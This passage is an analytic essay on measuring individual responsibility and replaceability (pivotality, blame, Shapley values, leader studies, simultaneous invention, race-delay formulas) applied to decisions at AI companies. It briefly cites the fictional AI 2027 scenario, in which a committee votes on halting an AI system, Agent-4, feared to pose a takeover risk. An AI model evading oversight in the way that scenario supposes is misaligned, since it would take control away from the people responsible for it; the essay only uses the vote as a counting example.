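Once we know the votes, a member's chance of being pivotal becomes a yes or no, which can be too crude. No single voter could have changed the result if a candidate won 11–0 or 7–4, but each of the seven came much closer to doing so.

Chockler and Halpern define a voter's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make the outcome depend on that voter. Anyone who is not a cause of the outcome under the Halpern–Pearl definition has a responsibility of zero. In an 11–0 win, five other people would have to switch before any remaining supporter became pivotal, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, *k* is zero for the six who voted for the winner, so each has a responsibility of 1, while the five who voted for the loser have a responsibility of zero.

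How much one vote counted on the Oversight Committee depends on how ties are settled, and Kokotajlo and colleagues give no rule for that. The vote is 6–4 in one ending of their story and 4–6 in the other, a difference of two switches. A single switch makes it 5–5. If a tie defeats the motion, each of the six was pivotal and has a responsibility of 1. If a tie carries it, none of them was, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. A single person was pivotal only if the chair breaks ties and was one of the six. That person is the chair, because the motion fails if the chair switches, but the chair can still carry it if anyone else in the majority switches.

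We also don't know what the motion was. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, but the vote is "to continue" in the race ending and "to slow down" in the other. If the motion is to stop Agent-4, which is already running, and ties defeat motions, a 5–5 vote leaves it running. In that case each of the six who vote to slow down is pivotal, while none of the six who vote to continue in the other ending could have stopped Agent-4 alone. If the motion is to authorise continued use, the reverse is true. So unless the chair breaks ties, the majority's members are individually pivotal in exactly one of the two endings, and which one could depend on how a clerk worded the motion.

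In a real committee, a 6–4 vote in favour would be fairly good evidence that the members had been open to persuasion. Ten coin-tossers produce that result about 21% of the time, while ten people who each favour the motion with probability 0.9 produce it about 1% of the time. *AI 2027* made up its 6–4 vote, so the score shows only that its writers thought of the decision as close.

In a simple vote, a responsibility of 1 means that the choice would have changed the outcome, but it may not mean this when one cause pre-empts another. Chockler and Halpern apply their measure to Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, which Suzy's rock hits first. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw without any further change, so her responsibility is 1, even though the bottle would have broken without her. If we don't allow a scenario in which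 Billy's accurate throw misses for no reason, we have to remove his throw as well, and her responsibility drops to 1/2.

### What the voter knew

Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, with each situation weighted by its probability. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

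People can't escape this kind of blame just by knowing little. A doctor who prescribes a drug without realising it is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure has no blame relative to what he believed. But a lawyer might argue that he should have known, because the danger was in the medical literature, and by that standard his blame is high. The Oversight Committee's members would struggle to plead ignorance, because the researchers have told them there is a serious chance of an AI takeover.

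Suppose such a member votes for the motion, which needs six votes, and expects each of the other nine to decide by a coin toss. If exactly five of them join her, her responsibility for its passing is 1. If six do, it is 1/2, and so on down to 1/5 if all nine do. Her degree of blame is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities, counting zero when the motion fails, which comes to about 0.36. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that passing the motion will lead to disaster, her blame for the disaster is a fifth of that, or about 0.07.

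Now suppose she expects each colleague to vote yes with probability 0.9. Her chance of being pivotal falls from 25% to 0.7%, but her degree of blame for the motion's passing falls only from 0.36 to 0.26. That small drop is reasonable for a measure of blame, but degree of blame would be a very bad measure of what she could have prevented.

Chockler and Halpern say that neither measure settles moral responsibility, which also depends on people's intentions and on what else they could have done. They also see a weakness in their measure of responsibility, which assigns a value of 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election. The hundred might reasonably feel that they share the responsibility. Halpern was working on a version based on the Shapley value to distinguish the two cases.

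### Dividing the credit

The usual way to measure someone's impact is to put a number on the but-for test by taking the value of the world as it is and subtracting its value without that person. When several people contribute to an outcome, these impacts need not add up to its total value. Suppose a safety programme needs signatures from two officials, and both sign. The programme would not have gone ahead if either had refused, so each official gets 100% of the credit and together they get 200%. If one signature had been enough and both had still signed, neither official would have made a difference, so neither would get any credit.

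*AI 2027* has the same problem on a larger scale. The six members of the majority together get 600% of the credit for the decision if ties defeat the motion, because each of them could have changed the outcome by switching sides, but 0% if ties carry it.

*Shapley values* (Sempere 2019), an essay popular among people who try to compare how much good charities do, argues for dividing credit with the Shapley value instead. To calculate it, we imagine the contributors arriving in every possible order, credit each with whatever their arrival adds, and take the average. The Shapley–Shubik index applies the same idea to voting. When both officials' signatures are necessary, the second to arrive adds the whole programme, and when one is enough, the first does. Each official arrives first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit in both cases.

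Sempere lists four properties that together single out this formula. The shares add up to the total. People who make equivalent contributions get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. A person's shares in two successive steps also add up to their share in the two combined, so nobody can claim more credit by joining last. These rules are attractive for dividing a prize or a bill. Under them, Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently, each get half the credit instead of none.

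| Vote in a committee of ten | But-for credit for each yes voter | But-for total | Responsibility of each yes voter | Shapley share of each yes voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4, six votes needed | 100% | 600% | 1 | 1/6 |
| 6–4, five votes needed | 0% | 0% | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 10–0, six votes needed | 0% | 0% | 1/5 | 1/10 |

The Shapley shares here divide the credit among those who voted yes. They are the same for both 6–4 votes, although switching any one of the six yes votes would have stopped the first motion but not the second. The shares therefore leave out the one difference that matters to someone deciding whom to persuade.

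Shares also depend on who counts as a separate contributor. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state with ten million people vaccinates 30% of them. A charity then sends out reminders, and the figure rises to 35%. If the government counts as a single contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten organisations, each of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000. In both cases, the reminders led to 500,000 extra vaccinations.

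Sempere recommends that people use the Shapley value to choose what to do, as well as to divide credit, because maximising it helps them coordinate. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both give to P, each has a but-for impact of 15, but the total is also only 15. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a but-for impact of 10 and the total is 20. People who maximise their but-for impact could therefore all choose the worse project. The Shapley value gives each person 7.5 for P and 10 for Q or R, so maximising it leads both to the better choice.

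But suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can complete P, which adds 15 units, or fund Q, which adds 10. If she compares her 7.5-unit share of P with the 10 units from Q, she funds Q and the world loses five units. The philosopher Derek Parfit had raised a similar objection to a simpler rule under which everyone claims an equal share of what a group achieves.

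A defender of the Shapley value can answer that Alice miscalculated. Bob's money is now part of her situation, so he should no longer count as a contributor whose choice is open. This gives the right answer, 15 against 10, because Alice is the only contributor left, and Sempere notes that the Shapley value for a single contributor is the but-for difference. The Shapley value therefore has less to correct when we know more about what other people will do.

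A formula for credit is more useful before anyone has committed, or when the same donors deal with one another every year and each adjusts to what the others did last time. Even then, Alice and Bob would do better to talk and agree to fund Q and R than to settle on a formula.

Another of Sempere's examples concerns GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first released only in part, for fear of misuse. Ten people each build and publish a copy, and all the damage, 10 million units, is done once the first copy is out. The but-for test assigns none of the damage to any of them, which seems far too lenient, and the Shapley value assigns each of them a million units. But someone who spent a year persuading one of the ten not to publish would have prevented none of the damage.

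## Would another person in the same post have chosen differently?

A voting index gives a seat the same value whoever holds it. But if everyone likely to hold the seat would vote the same way, it hardly matters which of them gets it, however often its vote is decisive. In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, the political scientist Fred Greenstein (1967) separated the importance of an action from that of the person who takes it, and he developed the distinction in a book two years later. Action dispensability is the extent to which the outcome would have come about without the person's action. Actor dispensability is the extent to which another person in the same position would have acted the same way.

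Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises past the red line and the operator on duty shuts it down. Her action was indispensable, since the plant would otherwise have exploded, but any trained operator would have done the same, so she herself was dispensable. Greenstein notes that, strictly speaking, the actor's personal characteristics are dispensable in such a case. Somebody had to be at the controls, but it made no difference whether that person was bold or timid.

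The operator is still counterfactually pivotal, but replacing her with another trained operator wouldn't make the plant safer. Actor dispensability also limits what people can achieve by refusing. A chief executive who refuses to start a training run may lose her job within a week, and then her refusal prevents the run only if her successor refuses too.

### When actions matter and when people differ

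In Greenstein's account, an action is more likely to change the outcome if the environment "admits of restructuring", if the actor is well placed in it, and if the actor has the right strengths. An environment admits of restructuring when a modest push can rearrange it. For example, a committee is easier to sway when it is evenly split than when its members agreed months ago. Position matters because a warning from the head of training will probably reach the board, while the same warning from a contractor may reach nobody. Strengths matter because not everyone who reaches the board could persuade it.

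Greenstein warns that we can't show that an environment was open to restructuring just by pointing out that one person restructured it, which would be circular. We need independent evidence, such as a record that the committee was split before that person spoke. He also observes that a skilled actor can make the environment more or less stable. If we take the situation on the day of the decision as given, we may therefore underestimate someone who spent the previous year creating it.

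Other conditions determine whether different people would act differently. Greenstein expects personality to matter more when a situation is ambiguous because it is new, complicated or full of conflicting signs. It also matters more when people face no penalty for departing from what others expect, and when they feel strongly about the issue.

The political scientist Stephen Benedict Dyson sees leaders as more or less interchangeable in routine business and in emergencies when, in Robert Jervis's phrase, the "room is on fire" and everyone runs. The reactor operator faced such an emergency. Between these extremes, Dyson sees a vast range of situations with several reasonable options, where different leaders will often choose differently.

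Decisions about dangerous AI can fall almost anywhere in this range. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has ambiguous evidence and no precedent, so its members' temperaments might matter a good deal. But if they all think that falling behind DeepCent would be a catastrophe, their temperaments would matter little, and replacing one of them would probably not change the decision.

### Choosing a fair replacement

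Whether another person would have chosen differently depends on who that person is. A randomly chosen citizen would run an AI company very differently from its present chief executive, but no board would appoint one. Greenstein suggests imagining how "other available actors" would have performed in comparable circumstances. That restriction rules out the citizen but may leave several candidates, and historians and philosophers have proposed ways to choose among them.

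The German sociologist Max Weber addressed the problem in a 1906 essay on objective possibility and adequate causation. His method is to change one element of the past, hold the other known facts fixed, and use general knowledge of how people and societies behave to judge what could have followed. For example, historians consider the battle of Marathon important because a Persian victory could well have put Greece under priestly rule. That outcome is an objective possibility because the Persians had supported priestly authority among other peoples they ruled. Weber thought that two shots fired in Berlin in March 1848, however, made little difference to the revolution there, because the city was so tense that some other incident would have set it off.

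Weber's method implies that we should change who holds the post and as little else as possible. Richard Nixon is a fair replacement for John F. Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis because, as Dyson points out, a small number of votes in the 1960 election would have made him president. A pacifist would not be, since American politics would have had to be very different for one to be elected.

Weber calls a cause adequate if it would have favoured the outcome under most other conditions that might have held, and accidental if it led to the outcome only because of an unusual combination of conditions. Woodward's distinction between insensitive and sensitive causation is much the same. For example, a chief executive's caution is an adequate cause of a pause in training if it would have led her to pause under most boards and in most markets.

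The American philosopher Sidney Hook asked in *The Hero in History* (1943) whether someone changed events through ability or through position. He called a person "eventful" if their actions changed the course of history. His example is the Dutch boy who saved a town by putting his finger in a leaking dike, which almost any passer-by could have done. An "event-making" person changes the course of history through exceptional intelligence, will or character. Hook's main example is Lenin, without whom he thought the October Revolution would not have happened.

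We can test whether the boy at the dike was dispensable by imagining another child in his place. Lenin is harder to test this way because he was what Hook called an event-making person, who finds a fork in the road but also helps to create it. Someone who took Lenin's place on the eve of the uprising would have inherited a party that he had spent months persuading to support it. A fair test has to replace him earlier, before he had shaped the choice. The same is true of a founder who has spent ten years hiring people who share her views. If we replace her on the morning of a decision, we treat her influence on those people as part of the situation her replacement faces.

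Northcott, in *Weighted Explanations in History* (2008), measures a cause's importance by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome under an alternative, which the historian must state. The choice of alternative depends on what we want to know, but once we have made it, the size of the difference is a matter of fact. Suppose a chief executive delays a release by three months. Her deputy would have delayed it by two, and the candidate the investors preferred wouldn't have delayed it at all. Her importance is one month compared with the deputy and three months compared with the investors' candidate. Two historians who give these different figures don't disagree, because they are comparing her with different people.

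When we don't know who else would have had the job, the natural solution is to average over the candidates, weighted by their chances of getting it. Suppose the deputy, who would have delayed the release by two months, had a 60% chance. The investors' favourite, who wouldn't have delayed it, had 30%, and a cautious researcher who would have delayed it by six months had 10%. The expected delay without the chief executive is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 6, or 1.8 months. She delayed the release by three months, so her being in the post added 1.2 months, although a journalist would probably credit her with all three.

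### Arguments from single cases

Occasionally another person does take over the same post in the middle of a crisis, and we can compare their choices. In January 1762, Prussia was close to defeat by Russia, Austria and France. Then Czarina Elizabeth, who detested Prussia, died. Her successor, Peter, idolised Prussia's king, Frederick the Great, and he made peace and ordered the Russian armies home. Byman and Pollack (2001), in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men*, argue that Frederick's victory is inconceivable without this change of ruler. It is a good case because Russian policy reversed even though the military situation was the same just before and just after Elizabeth's death.

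Usually the replacement is hypothetical, and the best evidence is what the other candidates wanted at the time. Byman and Pollack use this kind of evidence for Adolf Hitler. Most Germans wanted to revise the Treaty of Versailles, but few would have risked another major war to do it. Senior army leaders opposed invading France in 1940, and Hitler's generals thought Germany should not attack the Soviet Union in 1941. A different German leader might therefore have demanded territory without starting a continent-wide war. This evidence is imperfect because some of the generals objected only to attacking the Soviet Union before Britain was beaten, and because people sometimes do in office what they advised against beforehand.

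Byman and Pollack are replying to political scientists who left individuals out of their theories, such as Kenneth Waltz. Waltz argued that human nature can't explain why countries are sometimes at war and sometimes at peace, because human nature doesn't change. Byman and Pollack answer that people vary a great deal, so differences between leaders could explain some of the differences in what countries do. They also argue that accuracy matters more than simplicity, in response to the complaint that including individuals would make a theory too complicated. They expect individuals to matter most when power is concentrated in one person's hands, when institutions are in conflict, and in times of great change.

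They also admit to choosing "easy" cases, in which the individual's influence is obvious. This is reasonable for showing that individuals can matter, but it doesn't show how often they do. Lyndon Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War in 1965 is a much less clear case. It had enormous consequences, but Eisenhower and Kennedy had both put off deciding whether to send troops, and by 1965 South Vietnam would probably have fallen without American troops. Perhaps any president would have sent them. Dyson includes Kennedy and Vietnam among the counterfactuals worth thinking through, but he accepts that we can't rerun the same situation with a different leader.

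*Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (Jervis, 2013), a sceptical response to the renewed interest in leaders, discusses this difficulty. It is hard to tell whether a leader mattered by comparing her with her successor, because circumstances usually change along with the leader. Voters may have chosen the new leader because they already wanted a different policy, in which case the policy might have changed under the old leader too. The economy also affects who stays in power. American incumbents, for instance, win re-election more often during booms.

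### When chance removes a leader

Natural and accidental deaths partly solve this problem, because their timing has little to do with a country's economy. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used them to test whether economic growth depends on who is in charge. Of the 1,108 national leaders in their data, which covered 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, which might be responses to trouble in the country, and could analyse 57 of the deaths from illness or accident. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before the death with the five years after it.

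The changes in growth were larger than normal, with a variance 31% higher than if leaders made no difference. From this, Jones and Olken estimate that one standard deviation of leader quality is worth about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, a large effect. On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a death, as we would expect if successors were better about as often as they were worse. When they ran the same test with every death moved five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual.

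The mathematics of the test shows how it relates to Greenstein's two questions. If *J* is the variance of the changes in growth divided by the variance expected from chance alone, then

*J* − 1 = *Tθ*²(1 − *ρ*) / *σ*²

where *T* is the number of years on each side of the death, *θ* is the effect on growth of one standard deviation of leader quality, *ρ* is the correlation in quality between one leader and the next, and *σ* is the standard deviation of a country's annual growth. Roughly speaking, *θ* captures how much a leader's actions matter, and 1 − *ρ* captures how much successive leaders differ. If successors are exactly like their predecessors, *ρ* is 1 and a death changes nothing, even if leaders have immense power over the economy. The estimate of 1.5 points assumes that *ρ* is zero. If it were 0.75, the same data would imply an effect twice as large.

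In the study's best-known result, Jones and Olken found that the deaths of autocrats changed growth, with an estimated effect of 2.1 points per standard deviation, but found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effects were strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature. Parliaments and parties may constrain what leaders can do, so that *θ* is small, or elections and parties may select similar people, so that *ρ* is high. Jones and Olken favour the first explanation but acknowledge that they can't easily separate it from the second. The difference matters to anyone hoping to influence a leader, because persuading one achieves little if leaders are heavily constrained. If they are powerful but alike, persuading one could achieve a great deal, though replacing one with the next in line would not.

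We can learn little about any one leader from even a strong average effect. On Jones and Olken's figures, chance alone makes five-year growth averages differ by a standard deviation of about 3.8 percentage points, while the difference between two unrelated leaders adds only about 2.1. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. There are good historical reasons to credit some of that increase to the change of leader, but the statistical test can't establish it. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings try to estimate each leader's contribution. They find that average growth during a leader's time in office is largely useless as a measure of that contribution, and that autocrats are no more likely than democratic leaders to have statistically significant effects. The second finding should make us less confident in the contrast between autocrats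 and democratic leaders.

Jones and Olken also looked at outcomes other than growth. They found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but they saw no unusual changes in wars between countries or in civil wars. Wars are rare enough that they might have missed an effect, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about generalizing from the story of Elizabeth and Frederick.

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the same two economists studied 298 assassination attempts on leaders from 1875 to 2004, comparing the 59 that killed the leader with those that failed. Whether a bullet or bomb kills its target is often a matter of luck. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt, while the deaths of democratic leaders had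 no comparable effect on institutions. Some of this gap may come from the failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives may crack down on his opponents. The comparison therefore only approximates the effect of replacing one leader with another.

### Leaders with long careers and leaders without them

The correlation between one leader and the next depends on how organisations choose them. Gautam Mukunda, then at Harvard Business School, made this the centre of his book *Indispensable* (2012). He calls leaders filtered if they rose through a long series of posts in which colleagues and party elites could assess them and reject the unsuitable. Unfiltered leaders skipped most of this process. Abraham Lincoln, for example, had served only one term in Congress before he became president. In the chapter *Enter the Presidents*, Mukunda tests whether unfiltered leaders tend to have a high impact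 and whether their performance varies more than that of filtered leaders. He judges American presidents by historians' rankings and finds unfiltered ones among both the best and the worst.

If a filter removes everyone who would act unusually, the remaining candidates are much alike, and it doesn't matter much which of them gets the job. In Big Think's *Can Leaders Be Measured Like Baseball Players?*, Mukunda says that a company that replaces its head with the next most likely person will usually do about as well, but that once in a while the leader matters enormously. According to the Drucker Institute's *A Great Leader, Filtered Or Unfiltered*, he claims that without Jack Welch, the celebrated head of General Electric, another executive would have emerged and done very similar things.

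The evidence for the theory is weaker than the reasoning. Historians' rankings reflect the times as well as the person. Franklin Roosevelt had the chance to show greatness in a depression and a world war, and most presidents face neither. If countries are more willing to elect outsiders in a crisis, outsiders will look more consequential than they are. Deciding what a typical politician would have done also takes a lot of historical judgement. *Does experience really count for leaders*, a 2012 review in Fortune, questions some of Mukunda's judgements, including his view that Thomas Jefferson's part in the Louisiana Purchase was "minimal".

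Filtering also makes some choices more replaceable than others. Suppose that 5% of the people who might plausibly head an AI company would pause training on the evidence available, and the rest would continue. If the actual head continues, the chance that a randomly chosen alternative would have done otherwise is 5%, but if she pauses, it is 95%. So the same person can be dispensable if she makes the usual choice and nearly indispensable if she makes the unusual one. A chief executive can also be right that "anyone in my position would have done it" even though she was free to do something else.

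### The head of a leading AI company

Likely successors to such a post are similar for several reasons. Boards tend to promote people who have already built and sold successful systems, while people who think the work too dangerous often leave or never apply. Investors who have paid for computing power want someone who will use it. A close rival also makes delay look risky to almost anyone in the job, which makes the decision more like the one in Jervis's burning room. The deputy would probably make the same choice as the chief executive about whether to keep building more capable systems.

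Founders are a partial exception. They get the post by creating it, so no board has filtered them. Some also control enough votes to overrule their investors, which makes them something like autocrats without a legislature. On Mukunda's theory, their decisions should vary more, for better and for worse. But investors have filtered founders too, by giving billions to people who badly wanted to build advanced AI and not to people who thought nobody should. Founders may therefore be unusual in their management style, politics and tolerance for risk, yet quite alike on whether to stop.

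The answer probably varies from one decision to another within the same company. Almost every plausible head of the company might continue training models, but they might disagree about how long to test a model, whether to publish its weights or which government contracts to accept. Who holds the post could matter a great deal for those decisions. Whether it also matters to the world depends on what rival companies do.

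Research on other companies gives some support to the idea that chief executives differ. In a 2003 study, Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed managers who moved from one company to another and found that they tended to keep their habits in matters such as investment and borrowing. But boards may hire a manager because they already want what she usually does. If so, a different manager with the same reputation would have made the same choices.

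For an AI company, some kinds of evidence would be more useful than others:

- Minutes and memos from before the decision would show what the deputy and other candidates recommended at the time. This is the sort of evidence that Byman and Pollack have for Hitler's generals.
- The decisions of an acting head, during an illness for instance, would show how someone else behaves with the same board, money and rivals.
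- Similar decisions by very different people at several companies would suggest that the situation was doing most of the work, unless the same filter had selected all of them.
- A change of policy after a sudden death or illness would be better evidence than a change after a dismissal, because a board that dismisses someone often wants a new policy already.

None of this would come close to the 57 deaths that Jones and Olken needed to detect an average effect, because there are only a few leading AI companies and their heads rarely leave by chance. Even a dramatic departure may reveal little. OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman within days of his dismissal in November 2023, before anyone else had time to run the company differently. Memoirs and interviews will be plentiful, but people have reason to exaggerate their role in decisions that went well and to call decisions that went badly inevitable.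 A better method would be to ask the likely successors, separately and before an important decision, what they would do and why. If they all give the same answer as the chief executive, replacing her probably wouldn't change that decision. If they disagree, their answers would show which successors would choose differently, and how.

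## Would someone else have done the same, and how much later

The head of a company may make a choice that no one else in her job would have made and still not change the outcome, because a rival does what her company refused to do. Replaceability is how readily another person, company or state would do the same thing if the first did not. Developers of advanced AI often appeal to it when asked why they don't stop.

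### The argument that others will build it anyway

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." By "it" he meant AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and can work alone for weeks. He thinks the method is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computing power. If so, no company has a secret that could hold back the rest. He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on, because the rewards are enormous and nobody can enforce a ban.

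Amodei thought governments could still affect the pace. He wanted democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which he thought could slow autocracies down by a few years. Democracies could then spend some of their lead on building AI more carefully. On this view, the head of one AI company has little influence over when powerful AI arrives, but the officials who control chip exports have a good deal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees about export controls but objects to the ending of Amodei's essay, which he reads as a commitment to keep racing because others will go ahead regardless.

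In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil make the much broader claim that people will end up inventing "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same methods, whatever anyone chooses now. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate jobs. They compare civilisation to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

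Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent counterexamples: nuclear power, which the United States nearly gave up on, and human cloning, which nobody has developed. They argue that a country can easily restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, and that cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They consider nuclear weapons a better comparison for AI, because these have no substitute and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They also point out that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home in the early nineteenth century and the United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s.

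These two arguments support different conclusions. Amodei's "nearly as fast" is a claim about how soon the rest of the industry would make up for the loss of one company. Barnett and colleagues mostly argue that full automation will happen eventually, and they accept that people can delay it. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", and if a few engineers can bring the date forward, other people can presumably push it back. Someone could agree that machines will do nearly all jobs by 2100 and still think that one company's decision could move the date by years.

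Amodei and the founders of Mechanize would find it hard to continue their current work if they came to believe the opposite. That is a good reason to check their evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### The evidence from simultaneous invention

Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on inventions that two people made independently at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process that the world still uses to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed nearly identical designs for a telephone at the patent office, where Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

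The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such cases were normal. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, he calls independent multiple discovery "in principle the dominant pattern" in science and says that discoveries made only once need special explanation. He wrote "in principle" because he believed other people would have made many of these one-off discoveries too if the first publication had not led them to drop the problem. That is plausible, since few people finish a proof that someone else has just published. But it makes the claim hard to test, because a discovery made only once can then count as a multiple too.

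We also can't learn how common simultaneous discoveries are from a list of famous ones. Imagine 1,000 discoveries, each with only two teams working on it. Either team alone would take 20 years on average, with the same chance of success in each year it keeps working. When the first team succeeds, the second has about a 5% chance of succeeding within the next year, so around 49 of the 1,000 discoveries will look simultaneous. A list of those 49 could persuade readers that the first team rarely matters, but removing it in all 1,000 cases would delay the discoveries by an average of 20 years.

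The delay depends heavily on the number of candidates. With ten such teams instead of two, removing the one that got there first leaves nine, and the average delay falls to 20/9, or about 2.2 years. Bell and Gray's filings are good evidence that Bell had one close substitute, but not that he had a dozen.

Barnett and colleagues also cite civilisations that developed separately as evidence that societies arrive at "roughly the same technologies". When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, currency, street grids, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, although their society had developed apart from his for over 10,000 years. Critics reply that this comparison picks out the similarities. The Aztecs had no ocean-going ships like those that brought the Spanish to Mexico, for example. A shared invention can also have very different effects. Chinese printers had movable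 type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed Europe far more, partly because the Latin alphabet needs so few characters. Even if the claim about technologies is true, it may leave out most of what people care about in AI, such as who controls it and what it is trying to do.

Whether someone was replaceable also depends on how much a delay would have mattered. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. If the outcome is "somebody has the bomb by 1960", the people who ran the American project were perhaps replaceable. But a four-year delay would have mattered a great deal in the war with Japan.

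One of the essay's examples comes from AI. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so one company took the opportunity quickly, but the others took longer. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, and GPT-4 stayed at the top of it for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI was apparently harder to replace at that time than the essay's general rule implies.

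### Telling a front-runner from someone with leverage

In the film *Animal House*, a prankster steals a marching band leader's baton and leads the band down a dead-end alley. In *Leading The Parade*, John Wentworth claims that a real band would be confused for a moment and then continue along its route, though he admits he hasn't tried it. The person in front would look like the leader but have no effect on where the band goes.

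Wentworth, a researcher, asks which famous scientists made discoveries that someone else would soon have made anyway. He thinks Isaac Newton did, at least with calculus, because Gottfried Leibniz discovered it independently at about the same time. But he thinks that without Claude Shannon, the world would probably have waited decades for information theory. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid its foundations about 20 years before Shannon's work, but nobody else had made much progress towards his main ideas since, and no new instrument, data or demand had appeared to suggest that someone was about to.

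A discoverer is therefore more likely to have been a front-runner if others made the same discovery at about the same time, or if it came soon after something new made it possible. They are less likely to have been one if anyone could have done the work for a long time and nobody did. Wentworth looks for similar signs outside science. He doubts that particular campaigners made much difference to the abolition of slavery, because many countries abolished it at around the same time without much coordination. He is more likely to find people who made a difference in countries whose outcomes were very unlike those of similar countries, such as South Korea during its economic boom. Company founders are more likely to have mattered if they built several successful businesses or if the company declined after they left.

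Newton worked out his version of calculus in the 1660s but published no full account until 1704. Leibniz worked out his about ten years after Newton and published in 1684. Mathematicians would have had Leibniz's papers just as early if Newton had never worked on calculus. But without Leibniz, they might have waited much longer for anything they could use, even though calculus already existed in Newton's notes. So Leibniz was much easier to replace as a discoverer than as a publisher. The same could be true of an AI company that publishes its research when a rival has done the same work but kept it secret.

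Wentworth would like someone to take a long list of discoveries, estimate how much later each would have come without its discoverer, and sort the list. He has never seen anyone do it. When he asked GPT-4, he got answers that treated basically every discovery as replaceable, usually with the same generic argument about multiple discovery. People argue in much the same generic way when they say "someone else would have done it" about a particular company without looking at who would have done it and when.

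### How long the delay would be

Wentworth ends up asking how many years later the thing would have happened, which is a better question than whether someone was replaceable. This delay is the delay effect, the time by which a choice moves an outcome that would happen anyway. "Others would have done it" can mean the next morning or a generation later, and the difference matters a lot to anyone deciding what to do.

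We can at least measure how long the best AI model stays ahead. No model since GPT-4 has led Epoch AI's index for close to a year, and the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If the developer of one of these later leading models had withheld it, and every other release had gone ahead on schedule, the public would have waited at most a little over three months for a better model.

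That estimate assumes that everyone else carries on as before. Suppose that Aster, the imaginary company from earlier, is six months away from finishing a powerful system and two months ahead of its rival Beacon. Aster then stops for good. If Beacon continues at its old pace, it finishes in eight months. Aster never has the system, but its decision delays the first one by only two months.

However, Beacon's pace may depend on Aster. Perhaps Beacon has been copying Aster's published methods, training its models on the answers that Aster's models give, and raising money by warning investors that Aster is ahead. Without Aster it could slow down. On the other hand, it could hire Aster's engineers, rent its chips and win its customers, and so speed up. If *L* is the time Aster would have needed, *g* is the gap between the companies and *s* is Beacon's new pace as a multiple of its old one, the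 delay is

*D* = (*L* + *g*) / *s* − *L*

With a two-month gap, this gives:

| Beacon's pace after Aster stops | System that Aster would have finished in 6 months | System that Aster would have finished in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter slower | 4.7 months late | 6.7 months late |
| Unchanged | 2 months late | 2 months late |
| A quarter faster | 0.4 months late | 0.8 months early |

So the delay equals the gap only if Beacon's pace doesn't change. A fairly modest change in pace can more than triple the delay or turn it into an acceleration. We know very little about *s*. We know something about *g* because anyone can compare benchmark scores, although those scores are misleading if one company is holding back a much better model than the other.

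The calculation also leaves out what people do with the extra time and who ends up with the system. If Beacon is the more reckless company, Aster has gained two months but left the system to a worse builder. If Beacon feels safer without a competitor just ahead of it, it may test its system for longer than Aster would have.

Delaying one product can delay later ones by less, or not at all. Similarly, if Aster releases a chatbot three months early, later systems will not necessarily arrive three months early too, because researchers would have kept working and factories would have kept making chips during those months anyway. An early release speeds up later work only to the extent that it brings in money, people or ideas sooner.

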